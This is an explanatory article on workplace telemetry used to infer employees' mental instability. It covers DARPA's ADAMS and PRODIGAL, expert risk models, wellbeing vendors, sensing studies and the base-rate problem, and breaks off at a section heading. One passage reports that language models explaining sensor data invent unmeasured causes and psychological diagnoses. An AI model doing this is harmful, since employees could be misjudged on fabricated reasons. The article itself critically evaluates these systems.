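# Inferring Mental Instability from Workplace Telemetry and the Base-Rate Problem

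## What these systems record and what they claim to detect

Workplace telemetry is the data that work devices and software record about an employee's activity, such as logins, keystroke timing, messages, calendar entries, files opened and web pages visited. Employers have long kept such records for security and timekeeping. Some now use them to infer an employee's state of mind, or are offered software that would do so. The software turns the records into a psychological risk score, a number meant to express how likely the employee is to have some mental state, or to do some harm that people attribute to one. When the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the employee to someone in the organisation.

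"Mental instability" is a loose label, not a diagnosis, for what such a score is meant to detect. It can cover anything from a spell of depression to the theft of company secrets. Several of these things are rare in any one workforce, which creates the base-rate problem. When very few people have a condition, even a fairly accurate test can flag more people without it than with it.

### An idea from the US military

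In October 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). Dark Reading's *DARPA Developing Tech To Stop Insider Threats* (2010) quoted the announcement, in which DARPA said it was motivated by incidents such as "a soldier in good mental health becoming homicidal or suicidal". The same sentence also listed an innocent insider becoming malicious. DARPA wrote that investigators often find a trail of evidence after such events, sometimes an obvious one.

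The timing explains why a single programme took on suicide, killing and leaking, which need not have any cause in common. That July the Army had charged the intelligence analyst now known as Chelsea Manning with leaking classified video, and suicides among soldiers had been rising since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan began. The reasoning about trails also has a gap, because an investigator who works backwards from a disaster looks at the records of the one person who caused it and does not count the colleagues who left similar trails but caused no disaster.

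Work on a DARPA project to detect insider threats began in 2011. In Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats*, David Bader of Georgia Tech, one of the project's leaders, described software that would track a person's email, instant messages, file access and web traffic. He said analysts at the time faced thousands of anomalies a day, which the researchers wanted to cut to a short list. The researchers hoped to find people on a "slippery slope" before those people did anything illegal.

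### From log to flag

PRODIGAL, the system that Bader's team built, is useful to follow step by step because its makers published so much about it. The contractor Leidos, formerly part of SAIC, led the work with four universities. *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) describes the team's test of the system on the real computer activity of 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. A separate group at Carnegie Mellon University added invented misdeeds to real users' activity in those records.

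One of the planted cases, "Conspiracy Theory", concerns a model employee who stops taking medication for paranoid schizophrenia. Over several weeks the employee tells co-workers that the organisation is having them followed. The employee then emails a supervisor to resign and threatens to "defend" themselves if the organisation does not stop. An hour or two later the employee logs in from outside and deletes a vast number of shared files.

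The raw log comes from SureView, a monitoring program on each workstation. It records logons, emails, file actions, instant messages, print jobs, running programs and web addresses, on average about 1,000 events per person per working day. For this employee, the log would contain the resignation email, the remote login and a long run of file deletions, but no record of the weeks of spoken worry.

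PRODIGAL then reduces each person's day to about 100 numbers, called features. They include the number of emails sent, the time of the last logon, the number of file events on network drives and the ratio of web uploads to downloads. The resignation email containing the threat is counted simply as one more email sent.

The software compares each of a user's numbers for the day with the same number for every other user and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means that hardly anyone else's was as high. More than 100 detectors, which differ in their statistical method or in the activity they cover, then rate how unusual the whole day looks. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, explains how the system merges these ratings. It pools the days that each detector ranks in its top 1 percent and treats the pool as a provisional answer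 key. It starts with the detector that agrees best with the key, tries adding the detectors that least resemble the mix so far, and keeps those that do not weaken agreement with the key. It then averages the results to give each user one score per day.

That calculation uses no true cases. It treats the detectors' own consensus about what is unusual as the correct answer, so the score measures only unusualness.

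The system ranks all the user-days, about 150,000 in a month, and a security analyst works down from the top. The system has no fixed alarm level, so the threshold is in practice wherever the analyst stops, and every user-day above that point is flagged. The analyst can open a flagged day, see which activities raised the score, and judge whether the person's assigned tasks explain them.

In the example, the employee's mass deletion would probably raise the score, and the person who opens the resulting flag is looking for a saboteur. A colleague clearing out an old project folder might produce similar numbers, and an equally ill employee who deleted nothing might not be flagged.

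### What came of ADAMS

Goldberg and colleagues report results for sixteen months of data. Their main measure is the chance that the system ranks a random day with planted activity above a random day without any. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. PRODIGAL averaged 0.85, with monthly values between about 0.75 and 0.93. In one scenario, three employees conspire to steal company property. The best single detector for this scenario ranked the first incriminating day 17th in one instance and 13th in another, out of about 150,000. In most comparisons, the general-purpose mix did better than detectors written for particular kinds of crime.

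That is a respectable result for finding planted theft and sabotage. It is much weaker evidence about live use, because nobody knew what the 5,500 real people had been doing, so the team could not measure the true false-alarm rate. Reardon and colleagues call the false positive rate in their tests "exceptionally high", set aside the usual accuracy measures as uninformative, and leave trials under operational conditions to future work. ADAMS ran until 2016, and DARPA now lists it as complete.

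The published work contains almost nothing about the events that opened DARPA's announcement. None of the planted scenarios includes a suicide or a killing. Only "Conspiracy Theory" centres on a mental illness, and it does not appear in the sixteen months of results. DARPA took a different approach when it returned to suicide risk. Its *Teams Selected to Develop New Mental Health Screening Tool* (2023) describes a programme to give clinicians new information for screening service members.

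### Four kinds of system

PRODIGAL is an insider-threat tool, which means it looks for harm to an organisation by someone with authorised access. It is a research prototype built on a commercial product, SureView. *Analyzing Data To Pinpoint Rogue Insiders* (2011) reported that SureView, then sold by Raytheon, was already in use when it also won ADAMS money. Recording what employees do and searching for anomalies was thus established practice by then, while PRODIGAL's single daily score was an experiment. These systems treat mental health problems as a warning sign. Reardon and colleagues' list of worrying behaviours includes conveying "personal distress (health, family, finance)" from a work computer, alongside disabling event logs and bypassing access controls, and a psychosocial model from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory scored traits such as disgruntlement and stress.

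Wellbeing products analyze messages, and their makers present them as care. Two start-ups, Erudit AI and Autumn, described theirs to HR Brew in 2022 for *‘Burnout tech’ seeks to identify signs of workers’ mental distress*. Erudit's psychologists read random social media messages and used the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire, to train a program to judge text by its intensity. The company advertised daily figures for burnout risk, engagement and resignation risk. Autumn connected to the chat service Slack and employees' calendars. Its developers collected users' answers to questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which clinicians use to gauge depression, and looked for language patterns associated with those answers.

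Both firms reported results only for teams, with a minimum of seven people for Erudit and four for Autumn. Anyone with a manager's licence could open Erudit's dashboard, and clients could share the figures more widely. Autumn said that employees opted in, and that a burnout signal led to reminders about mental health benefits or a suggestion to schedule a holiday. Erudit let clients decide how to respond. These details come from the vendors themselves, and both had few customers. Autumn had 16 client organisations and Erudit had "over two dozen" in the US. Erudit's chief executive told HR Brew "We diagnose", but also said that the data was "not considered health information" because it covered teams. In the same article, Pamela Dixon of the World Privacy Forum warned against mistaking such technology for a diagnosis.

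Emotion recognition infers a person's feelings or intentions from data, here from their face or voice. EU law limits the term to inference from biometric data, so analysing typed messages may fall outside it. *The Silent Signals of Burnout*, an opinion piece by Hsu (2026), the chief medical officer of the voice-analysis vendor Canary Speech, describes signs of burnout that workplaces miss. It does not establish that employers use the technology to find burnout. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that companies track the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, and that in 2026 Burger King announced a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that notes whether they say please and thank you. Checking for polite words is very different from detecting depression, but the same microphones could supply audio to software that attempts it.

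Academic researchers have gone further by collecting physiological data. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that used wristbands, phones and Bluetooth beacons to record heart rate, skin temperature, sleep, and movement between rooms, and tried to estimate workers' stress, anxiety or mood.

Productivity scoring is the most firmly established of the four and involves no psychological claim. Amazon tracks many of its warehouse workers continuously through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. A 2022 *New York Times* investigation, cited by Scientific American, found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time. Ill health can affect these scores even when no one is looking for it. An employee who has depression or is on a new drug may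 start late, work slowly or stop more often. A manager who sees the score fall may guess at the reason, or may act on the score without considering illness. In a pending lawsuit, 26 Meta employees allege that the company used scores built from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email to choose whom to lay off.

### What language models have changed

The ADAMS researchers found the content of messages hard to analyze. They sketched a detector for a "Rager", an employee given to abusive and threatening outbursts, but did not fully develop it in the project's first phase because it depended on free text. Their only sentiment experiment used instant messages, because they thought people were less guarded there than in email. They sorted 500 messages from 20 user-days into negative and non-negative, trained a simple classifier on them, and reached 70 percent accuracy at detecting negative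 sentiment, but took the work no further. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the messages were negative. If 70 percent were non-negative, a program that labelled every message non-negative would have been just as accurate.

A large language model needs no such training set. An employer can write a plain instruction, such as to find messages that express hopelessness, and run it on every channel in the company's chat. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, the chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, says that these models let employers find out how people feel about particular issues, how strong the emotion is and what they intend. Qualtrics sells similar software, so he has an interest in the claim, but he is right that employers can now easily process text they used to store and ignore.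 Granger wants limits, and distinguishes "listening", which employers disclose and aggregate, from "monitoring", which is often secret and can lead to punishment.

The market has widened accordingly to include tools sold as a way to catch toxic managers before the human resources department hears a complaint (Dunham, 2026, *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*). These tools monitor the people who would normally read the dashboard. Sentiment analysis can still detect a falling mood in a team but not the cause (Green, 2026, *Employee listening*). A week of negative chat messages may come from a reorganisation, a bereavement or a minor office problem, and a language model can write a fluent explanation based on any of them.

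### How common the monitoring is

The broadest recent figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (February 2025), which reports an employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to the OECD's summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, about 90 percent of firms in the United States have at least one tool for monitoring workers, compared with an average of 67 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32 percent in Japan. These figures include software that only logs working hours, and the tools need not involve AI.

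One item on the OECD's list is closer to the subject, monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), 55 percent of US firms monitor workers' conversations. Another item on the list covers fatigue or alertness, but none of the fifteen covers inferring mental illness.

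Workers report lower figures. For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37 percent of workers and the entry and exit of 36 percent. The two surveys are compatible, since a firm counts as an adopter even if it monitors only some of its staff, and staff may not know they are monitored. Together they show that many workplaces collect data that could be used for psychological scoring, but they don't establish how many employers compute such a score.

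### What "mental instability" may stand for

Anyone judging a system needs to know which condition or event its score refers to. "Mental instability" can refer to at least five, which differ in how long they last, how common they are and who should respond.

- A common disorder such as depression. It typically lasts for weeks or months, many people who have it go on working, and a clinical interview can confirm it.
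- Acute psychosis or mania, in which a person loses touch with reality, or mood and energy rise so far that judgement suffers. The employee in "Conspiracy Theory" is an example. Such an episode calls for prompt medical care.
- A suicidal crisis, which can come and go within hours or days. Speed matters here in a way it does not for depression. By Goldberg and colleagues' figures, a monthly PRODIGAL run could take ten days to load the data, two to compute features and seven to score them, and even the version they set up for security staff produced scores only once a week.
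- Violence against other people. This is an act and not an illness, and people with no disorder commit it.
- Insider harm, meaning theft, sabotage, leaking or plain carelessness. In most of the ADAMS scenarios the motive is money, ambition, a grievance or espionage.

The wellbeing vendors advertise that they detect burnout, which is none of these. The World Health Organization describes it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed". By this description, burnout has as much to do with the workplace as with the person.

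Evidence that a system can detect one item on this list is not evidence that it can detect the others. The evidence for each system depends on its ground truth, the outcome against which developers train or test it. The ground truth was a set of planted misdeeds for PRODIGAL, employees' answers to questionnaires for Autumn, and psychologists' judgements of strangers' messages for Erudit. A product could do well against any of these without evidence that it can recognise, say, a manic episode.

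### Four terms for judging a flag

Once the condition has a name, every employee falls into one of four groups.

| | Has the condition | Does not have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | True positive | False positive |
| **No flag** | False negative | True negative |

The base rate is the share of the monitored group that has the condition during a stated period. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the condition.

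Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. An employee who has just been flagged, or a manager who has to respond, needs a figure from the top row, the share of flagged people who have the condition. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the system. It is easy to confuse with the column measures. Reardon and colleagues, for example, blame their "exceptionally high" false positive rate on the scarcity of malicious days. Scarcity raises the share of flags that fall on innocent days, but it does not change the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent days that a system flags.

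Base rates in research can also be very different from those in an office. One ADAMS data set had 12 planted insiders among 5,500 people, about two in a thousand. In one study that Nepal and colleagues review, researchers split nurses into more and less anxious groups at the median questionnaire score. This puts about half the nurses in the more anxious group, however anxious they are overall.

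## Checking whether digital behaviour reveals mental ill-health

Anyone assessing a vendor's score needs to know what ground truth the vendor tested it against. Common choices are a clinical interview, a questionnaire, a manager's opinion and a recorded incident. A claim of "90 percent accuracy" means something different for each, and very little if the vendor does not say which it used.

A clinical interview is the closest thing to a reference standard for a disorder such as depression. A trained interviewer goes through the diagnostic criteria with the person, asks how long the symptoms have lasted and how much they interfere with daily life, and considers other explanations. Interviews are slow and expensive, and none of the sensing studies described below relied on them.

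Researchers mostly use questionnaires instead. The PHQ-9, which Autumn used to develop its product, asks how often nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep, trouble concentrating and thoughts of self-harm, have bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians usually look more closely at anyone who scores 10 or above. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019) pooled studies that compared the PHQ-9 with clinical interviews. At that cut-off, it identified 88 percent of people with major depression and wrongly flagged about 15 percent of people without it. A system that learns to predict PHQ-9 scores is therefore trained to reproduce the results of a screening test that makes a fair number of mistakes. The test also depends on candid answers, which employees have reasons not to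 give an employer.

A manager's opinion is easier to collect, but it reflects what the manager happens to notice and how well the manager and employee get on. Incident records cover events such as theft or assault, which are often what the employer most wants to prevent, but such incidents are rare and the records contain only those that came to light.

Even with a good questionnaire, what people say they feel can differ from what their bodies show. Das Swain and colleagues called this the "semantic gap" in 2022 and found that it limits prediction. Language better predicted the stress and anxiety that people reported, while behaviour such as sleep better predicted physical arousal. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) discusses this result and finds little progress towards a solution. A vendor could thus improve its accuracy figure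 by choosing as ground truth whichever measure its sensors predict best, without getting any better at detecting illness.

### A model of experts' opinions

The psychosocial model from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) shows that a system can closely match its ground truth without anyone learning whether it works. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) describes each step of building the model.

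The researchers began with twelve indicators, which they chose with human resources (HR) staff and managers at the laboratory: disgruntlement, not accepting feedback, anger management issues, disengagement, disregard for authority, poor performance, stress, confrontational behaviour, personal issues, self-centredness, lack of dependability and absenteeism. Managers would record an indicator when the behaviour was severe enough to cause concern. None of the indicators comes from computer logs, although the researchers planned to combine the model with workstation monitoring. Two indicators resemble symptoms of mental ill-health. "Stress" describes an employee who appears to be under strain they have difficulty handling, and "disengagement" describes one who is withdrawn, keeps to themselves and avoids meetings.

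The researchers then asked HR experts for the probability of each behaviour, but concluded that the answers were inflated. People may overestimate rare and unpleasant events when they have to put a probability on them, so the researchers asked instead how many employees in a workforce of about 4,000 would show each behaviour in a year. They thought these answers more realistic. The new estimates were 3 percent for severe stress (120 people), 4 percent for disengagement (160 people) and 10 percent for self-centredness, the highest of the twelve behaviours. The twelve frequencies add up to 0.56 per employee, so managers in such a workforce would have more than 2,200 worrying behaviours to record every year. Anyone supplying a vendor with assumptions about their own workforce should also estimate counts rather than probabilities, and check them against personnel records if possible.

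Twelve yes-or-no indicators can combine in 4,096 ways, too many for anyone to rate. Two HR experts therefore rated the risk in 110 invented scenarios, and an algorithm estimated the rest. The researchers compared the model's scores with the same two experts' scores for 61 cases and found an R² of 0.92. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for, and a value of 1 would be a perfect match.

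A harder test used ten other members of the laboratory's staff, nine from HR and one line manager. Each sorted 24 invented employees from "no concern" to "highest concern". The researchers trained the model on nine people's ratings and predicted the tenth person's, leaving out each person in turn. R² fell to about 0.60. A plain weighted sum of the indicators did almost as well, at 0.59, while counting them reached only 0.25.

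The ten raters agreed fairly well overall. They disagreed most about the employee who showed only disengagement and stress. On a scale from 1 to just under 100, two raters gave this case 73 and 74, while two others gave it 1 and 2. The raters agreed most closely about an employee who was disgruntled, angry and dismissive of authority, whom they scored 89 on average. An employee who showed stress and personal issues averaged less than 9.

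The model still rates such a person as a risk. Its scores fall into two groups with a gap between them, and everyone above the gap shows at least one of the five indicators that the experts weighted most heavily, which include disengagement. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that the gap could serve as a natural threshold for closer monitoring. Under that rule, an employee who had withdrawn because of depression could be monitored more closely for the withdrawal alone.

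Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the model on real incidents, and they make no judgement about whether the experts' opinions predict anything. To find out, they say, researchers would need to record the indicators for several years without using them, record what employees do, and compare the two. A buyer can ask any vendor for such a study.

### What sensors have predicted among real employees

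Sensing studies at least compare their predictions with information from the people being studied. Nepal and colleagues surveyed only studies of people doing their own jobs, excluding simulated offices, so these studies are closer than most to an employer's situation. The following four tried to detect stress, anxiety or mood.

| Workers | Data | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Heart rate and steps | Anxiety questionnaire, split at the median | About 58% correct |
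| Hospital staff | Movement between rooms, wristband and sensor shirt | Own ratings of stress, anxiety and mood, in two groups | 58% correct |
| 10 construction workers | Heart rate, sweat response and skin temperature | Cortisol in saliva, in three levels | About 73% correct |
| 39 employees of a Japanese company | Sweat response, skin temperature and movement | Own scores out of 100 the next day | Average error of 13.5 points for stress and 14.1 for mood |

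Guessing would have been right about half the time for the nurses, so the wristband improved accuracy by about eight percentage points. The result for construction workers is better, but it comes from ten people, and the hormone cortisol can rise with hard physical effort as well as with worry. The Japanese figures are hard to judge without knowing how much the employees' scores varied from day to day.

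Tesserae was a much larger project, and for several years it was the main test of whether this could work in offices. Researchers used wristbands, a phone app, Bluetooth beacons and social media to gather data from 757 information workers across the United States, and tried to predict 19 measures ranging from anxiety and sleep to personality and job performance. Nepal and colleagues report that combining all the sources reduced the error for mood, anxiety and sleep by up to 13.9 percent, which would cut an average error of 20 points to about 17. That gain is useful for studying how sleep and mood are related across hundreds of people, but it would not tell a manager which of those people is unwell. It also required far more intrusive data than an office computer produces.

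Keyboard and mouse data are closer to workplace telemetry. In a 2023 laboratory experiment at ETH Zurich, Naegelin and colleagues had 90 people do office tasks and put some of them under pressure. Typing and mouse movements predicted how stressed the participants felt better than their heart rate did. This is evidence that such data can carry information about stress, but the experimenters caused the stress, the session was short, and everyone did the same work, whereas nobody controls the tasks in an ordinary office. The experiment also did not examine depression or any other disorder.

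### What phones and language models add

Research on students has longer records and more recent methods. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used phone data from 215 Dartmouth College students, collected between 2017 and 2022. The phones recorded sleep, movement, location and phone use, and the students regularly answered the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety. The study used one week of phone data to predict whether a student's answers a week later would be normal, mild, moderate or severe.

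They scored each program by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect program scores 1. The best program averaged 0.58 over the four levels. For severe symptoms, 92 percent of its alarms were correct, but it missed about half the cases.

The program had a large advantage, however, because it had been trained on earlier records from the same students and was given each student's identity. Without the student's identity, the average fell to about 0.29, and the F1 for severe symptoms fell from 0.64 to 0.06. Only about 4 percent of the alarms for severe symptoms were then correct. Much of the program's success may have come from learning which students usually reported severe symptoms. An employer that starts using a new product has no such history for its staff, so the lower figures are more relevant.

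Feng and colleagues also gave the data to language models, which averaged about 0.44 even with worked examples. Without examples, GPT-4.1 put nearly everyone in the "mild" category, while the smallest of three Qwen3 models put everyone in "normal".

Those models are now old, and later ones with more structure around them have done better. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among several agents, all running on GPT-5.4. Separate agents examined changes in sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use. Another combined their findings, and a last one estimated how the person would now answer the questionnaire. The task was to say whether symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days.

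In a test on 124 students, the system was right about depression 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always answering "the same". For anxiety, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. The gains were larger in a second group, but it had only 40 students. GPT-5.4, given the same kind of data with simpler instructions, did worse on the 124 students than always answering "the same". The full system also needs each person's earlier questionnaire score, which an employer would normally have to ask for. Newer models may interpret the data better, but they cannot recover facts that the sensors did not record.

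High F1 scores can also reflect how common a condition is in the sample. *Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lopez, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of up to 0.79 for anxiety, 0.78 for depression and 0.77 for stress, from 88 students. But between 54 and 61 percent of the participants screened positive on the questionnaires. With about 61 percent positive for anxiety, a program that called everybody anxious would have an F1 of about 0.75. An employer can learn little from the study about conditions that affect a small share of staff, and its participants were students in a pandemic.

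Written language gives somewhat firmer evidence, because at least one study checked its predictions against medical records. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt et al., 2018) studied 683 hospital patients who shared their posts, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression on file. Using posts from before the diagnosis, the researchers' program ranked a patient with depression as more likely to have it than a patient without it about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People write differently to colleagues in a work chat than to friends on Facebook, so the program's accuracy may differ there.

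### Moving from a study to a particular workforce

Results like these are often weaker when researchers test a program on people unlike those in its training data. Ji and colleagues describe two examples. Müller and colleagues found that location data predicted depression substantially less well in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. The GLOBEM project compared programs across several years of student data and found that results within one data set differed greatly from results across data sets. The programs had difficulty even when moved from one group of students to another, and moving from students to a night shift or a sales team is a bigger step.

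Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), however, combined data from more than one long-running study in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* and concluded that programs trained on such mixed data "may generalize" to other groups. That is a reason to prefer a vendor with varied training data, but such data does not replace a test on the buyer's own workforce.

Results also depend on how researchers divide their data, because a program tested on people it was trained on can do well simply by recognising them, as in the Dartmouth study. Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues, in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, re-examined several published methods under conditions closer to real use. None came near its reported performance, and they barely beat very simple guesses. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor tested the product on people,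 and preferably on whole organisations, that were absent from its training data.

Employees also have more at stake than study volunteers, who lose nothing by looking unwell. Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, point out that researchers have mostly evaluated these technologies away from the incentives and power relations of a real workplace. They also cite cases in which people disagreed with a system's inferences about them. One explanation was that the sensors lacked information about what the person was working on.

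Marketing material most often skips the step from a pattern in a group to a conclusion about an individual. In a study of 603 information workers that Nepal and colleagues review, people who slept less and were less active tended to have less stable moods. That can be true on average even if hundreds of them do not fit the pattern. Feng and colleagues looked at which kinds of phone data were most useful for each student, and found that time spent on foot was almost the only thing that mattered for one student and almost irrelevant for another. A manager who learns that "reduced activity is associated with depression" therefore still knows very little about an employee whose activity has fallen.

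### One signal with many causes

Suppose an employee starts logging in an hour later, sends fewer messages and stops joining optional meetings. Depression could produce this pattern, but so could a change in a child's school hours, a parent who needs care, a deadline, a new medicine that causes morning drowsiness, or a backlog after two weeks' leave. An autistic employee may have muted the chat to concentrate. Someone writing in a second language may keep messages short and plain, which sentiment software may score as cold or hostile.

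*Under Pressure* (Brun, Lucas and Becerik-Gerber, 2025) reports interviews with eight office workers at the University of Southern California. All eight had taken part in a four-month study that used wristbands, audio recorders and measurements of office conditions to detect and map stress. One described a supervisor who wanted immediate answers. Another was giving an online lecture from a room without a window while her husband was out of work. The sensors might have detected the workers' stress, but they could not have detected that one worker's husband was unemployed.

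Two of the workers cut themselves off from colleagues for different reasons. One kept his partition windows closed to avoid interruptions, which helped him manage stress. The other stayed in her office when she was upset because she did not want to be emotional in front of others. Both would look "disengaged" in the PNNL model. Telemetry could also make recovery look like a problem. One man interviewed checked his personal email for ten or fifteen minutes as a breather, and others went for a walk. Productivity software could record either as time away from work.

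Language models can hide this uncertainty because they readily supply a reason. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to explain days on which a student's sleep, activity or mood was unusual. Another model checked each of the 14,922 explanations for sixteen possible faults, such as naming a cause that the data did not support. The explanations usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause that nobody had measured, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. With a simple instruction, the checks for unsupported causes were positive 30 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the data set, and the checks for unsupported diagnoses or psychological states were positive 17 to 22 percent of the time.

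Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the faults by about 40 percent overall. Giving them more data did not reliably help. The data set with the most detail about students' classes and schedules had the highest rate of faults, probably because those details made it easier to build a plausible story. Office calendars would offer similar material. The exact rates are uncertain because two human reviewers agreed only three-quarters of the time on whether an explanation had any fault. Larger models may be more careful, and an employer who tries one can test this with little effort by asking it to explain ordinary weeks whose real causes are already known.

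### Errors that fall unevenly

A system that is accurate on average can also fail for some groups. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk*, examined predictions from phone data and found that the behaviour associated with depression was inconsistent across demographic and socioeconomic groups. The program sometimes rated a group with more depression at lower risk than a healthier group. Employees in the group with more depression would then be less likely to receive any help that depended on the score.

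Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found a similar problem in text written by Black and White English speakers in the United States. Frequent use of "I" and related words, which psychologists have long treated as a sign of depression, was associated with more severe depression among White participants but not among Black participants. Programs that predicted depression fairly well for White participants did poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black participants' language. Collecting more varied data may not be enough if the words carry less information about depression in some groups.

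Neither study used workplace data, but they give good reason to ask a vendor for sensitivity and specificity by sex, age, ethnicity, disability and first language, and for the number of people behind each figure. In a workforce of a few hundred, some of these groups will be too small for the employer to check the vendor's figures.

### An outside test of a commercial product

The best evidence about the products employers buy comes from independent tests of those products, rather than from studies of researchers' prototypes. Cigna, an American health insurer, offered the public an online test that scores stress from recorded speech, and described it as "clinical grade". Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023) checked that claim in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress based on speech*. They found that the scores were not repeatable when people retook the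 test, and that they agreed poorly with an established measure of stress.

Repeatability is a useful first check because testing it requires no diagnosis. If a score changes a great deal between two readings while the person has not changed, it cannot be measuring anything stable about them. A works council could ask for a trial in which volunteers supply two ordinary weeks of data and see both scores. A product that passes may still be inaccurate, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time. The failure of Cigna's voice-analysis test shows that a large company can offer the public a psychological test, with a clinical-sounding description, on inadequate evidence. It does not prove that a product that analyses messages would also fail.

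### Whether mental illness predicts violence or insider harm

Security tools that screen for mental illness also depend on the illness predicting violence or theft. If it does not, even a system that detected the illness perfectly would not help to prevent those acts.

Mental illness is modestly linked to violence. Swanson, McGinty and colleagues (2015), in *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide*, review large US surveys in which people with serious mental illness were more likely than others to report violent behaviour. Most people with serious mental illness reported none, and the illness accounted for only about 4 percent of violence in the population. Alcohol and drug misuse is a stronger predictor. "Mental illness" is also too broad a category, because a person in an acute psychotic episode and a person with mild anxiety do not present the same risk. If an employer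 treats signs of depression as evidence of danger, nearly all the people it flags will pose no threat.

The evidence on insider harm points more towards grievances than illness. Greitzer and colleagues cite a study of sabotage and other attacks in which 85 percent of the insiders had a prior grievance, and in 92 percent of the sabotage cases the grievance concerned their employment. Another study, of 62 deliberate security breaches, linked sabotage with strained relationships, substance abuse and job changes, and linked espionage with changes in a person's finances. Several of these factors can harm mental health or result from poor mental health, but none is a diagnosis.

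The case for watching for warning signs rests largely on studies like Shaw and Fischer's, of ten insiders who had attacked their employers' computer systems. Nine of the ten were in a serious crisis at work. Signs of disgruntlement had appeared between one and 48 months before the attack, and managers had known of personnel problems for weeks or months. Shaw and Fischer concluded that timely help with the person's anger, pain, anxiety or psychological impairment could have prevented most of the attacks. In several cases managers had instead made matters worse. Similarly, in a study of insider crime in banking and finance, the offender had already attracted official attention in 80 percent of cases for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work, and in 97 percent of those cases other people at work knew about it.

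*Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) draws on cases of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, studied by the US Defense Department research centre that Lang directs. All but one appear to have joined the government without intending to betray it, and developed money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties later, so checking people only when they are hired would miss almost all of them. In most incidents, Lang writes, someone noticed worrying behaviour and either did not report it or reported it to people who handled it badly.

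This is a serious argument, and an employer would be foolish to ignore an angry employee who has just lost a promotion and is making threats. But the argument has the same weakness as DARPA's talk of trails, because the researchers started with known offenders rather than everyone who is late or argues. PNNL's estimates suggest that plenty of honest employees behave in similar ways. In a single year, about 6 percent of its staff would show serious confrontational behaviour, 7.5 percent would disregard rules or authority, and 8 percent would have personal problems that interfered with work. Very few of them would go on to commit sabotage. Known offenders may also be unusual, since a calm and well-liked thief is less likely to be investigated. And colleagues who know that someone committed an offence will remember that person's earlier behaviour differently.

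Pfleeger and colleagues made a related objection in 2010, arguing that malicious insiders are too few and too varied for any set of personal characteristics to identify reliably. Greitzer and colleagues quote this objection and reply that they would combine such characteristics with computer activity and other sources. That may well improve the predictions, but measuring the improvement would require a study that follows both offenders and non-offenders.

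The warning signs in these cases were mostly things that colleagues saw and heard, so they don't show that telemetry is the right way to look for such signs. Lang argues that people who know an employee are still better than software at interpreting this behaviour, and recommends making it easier for them to report concerns and making sure that someone responds well. The thefts also often leave little for software to record. In one study that Lang cites, 73 percent of insiders who removed sensitive material did so without using technology, most often by carrying it out in a bag or under their clothes.

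## Calculating what a flag means when the condition is rare

Suppose a vendor has passed every check so far. It has named the condition its product detects, tested the product against clinical interviews at organisations it had never worked with, and found a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Those figures are high compared with those in the sensing studies. An employer with 10,000 staff buys the product and wants to know how many of its flags will be right. The employer cannot calculate this from sensitivity and specificity alone, because the answer also depends on how many of the 10,000 have the condition.

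### One system at three base rates

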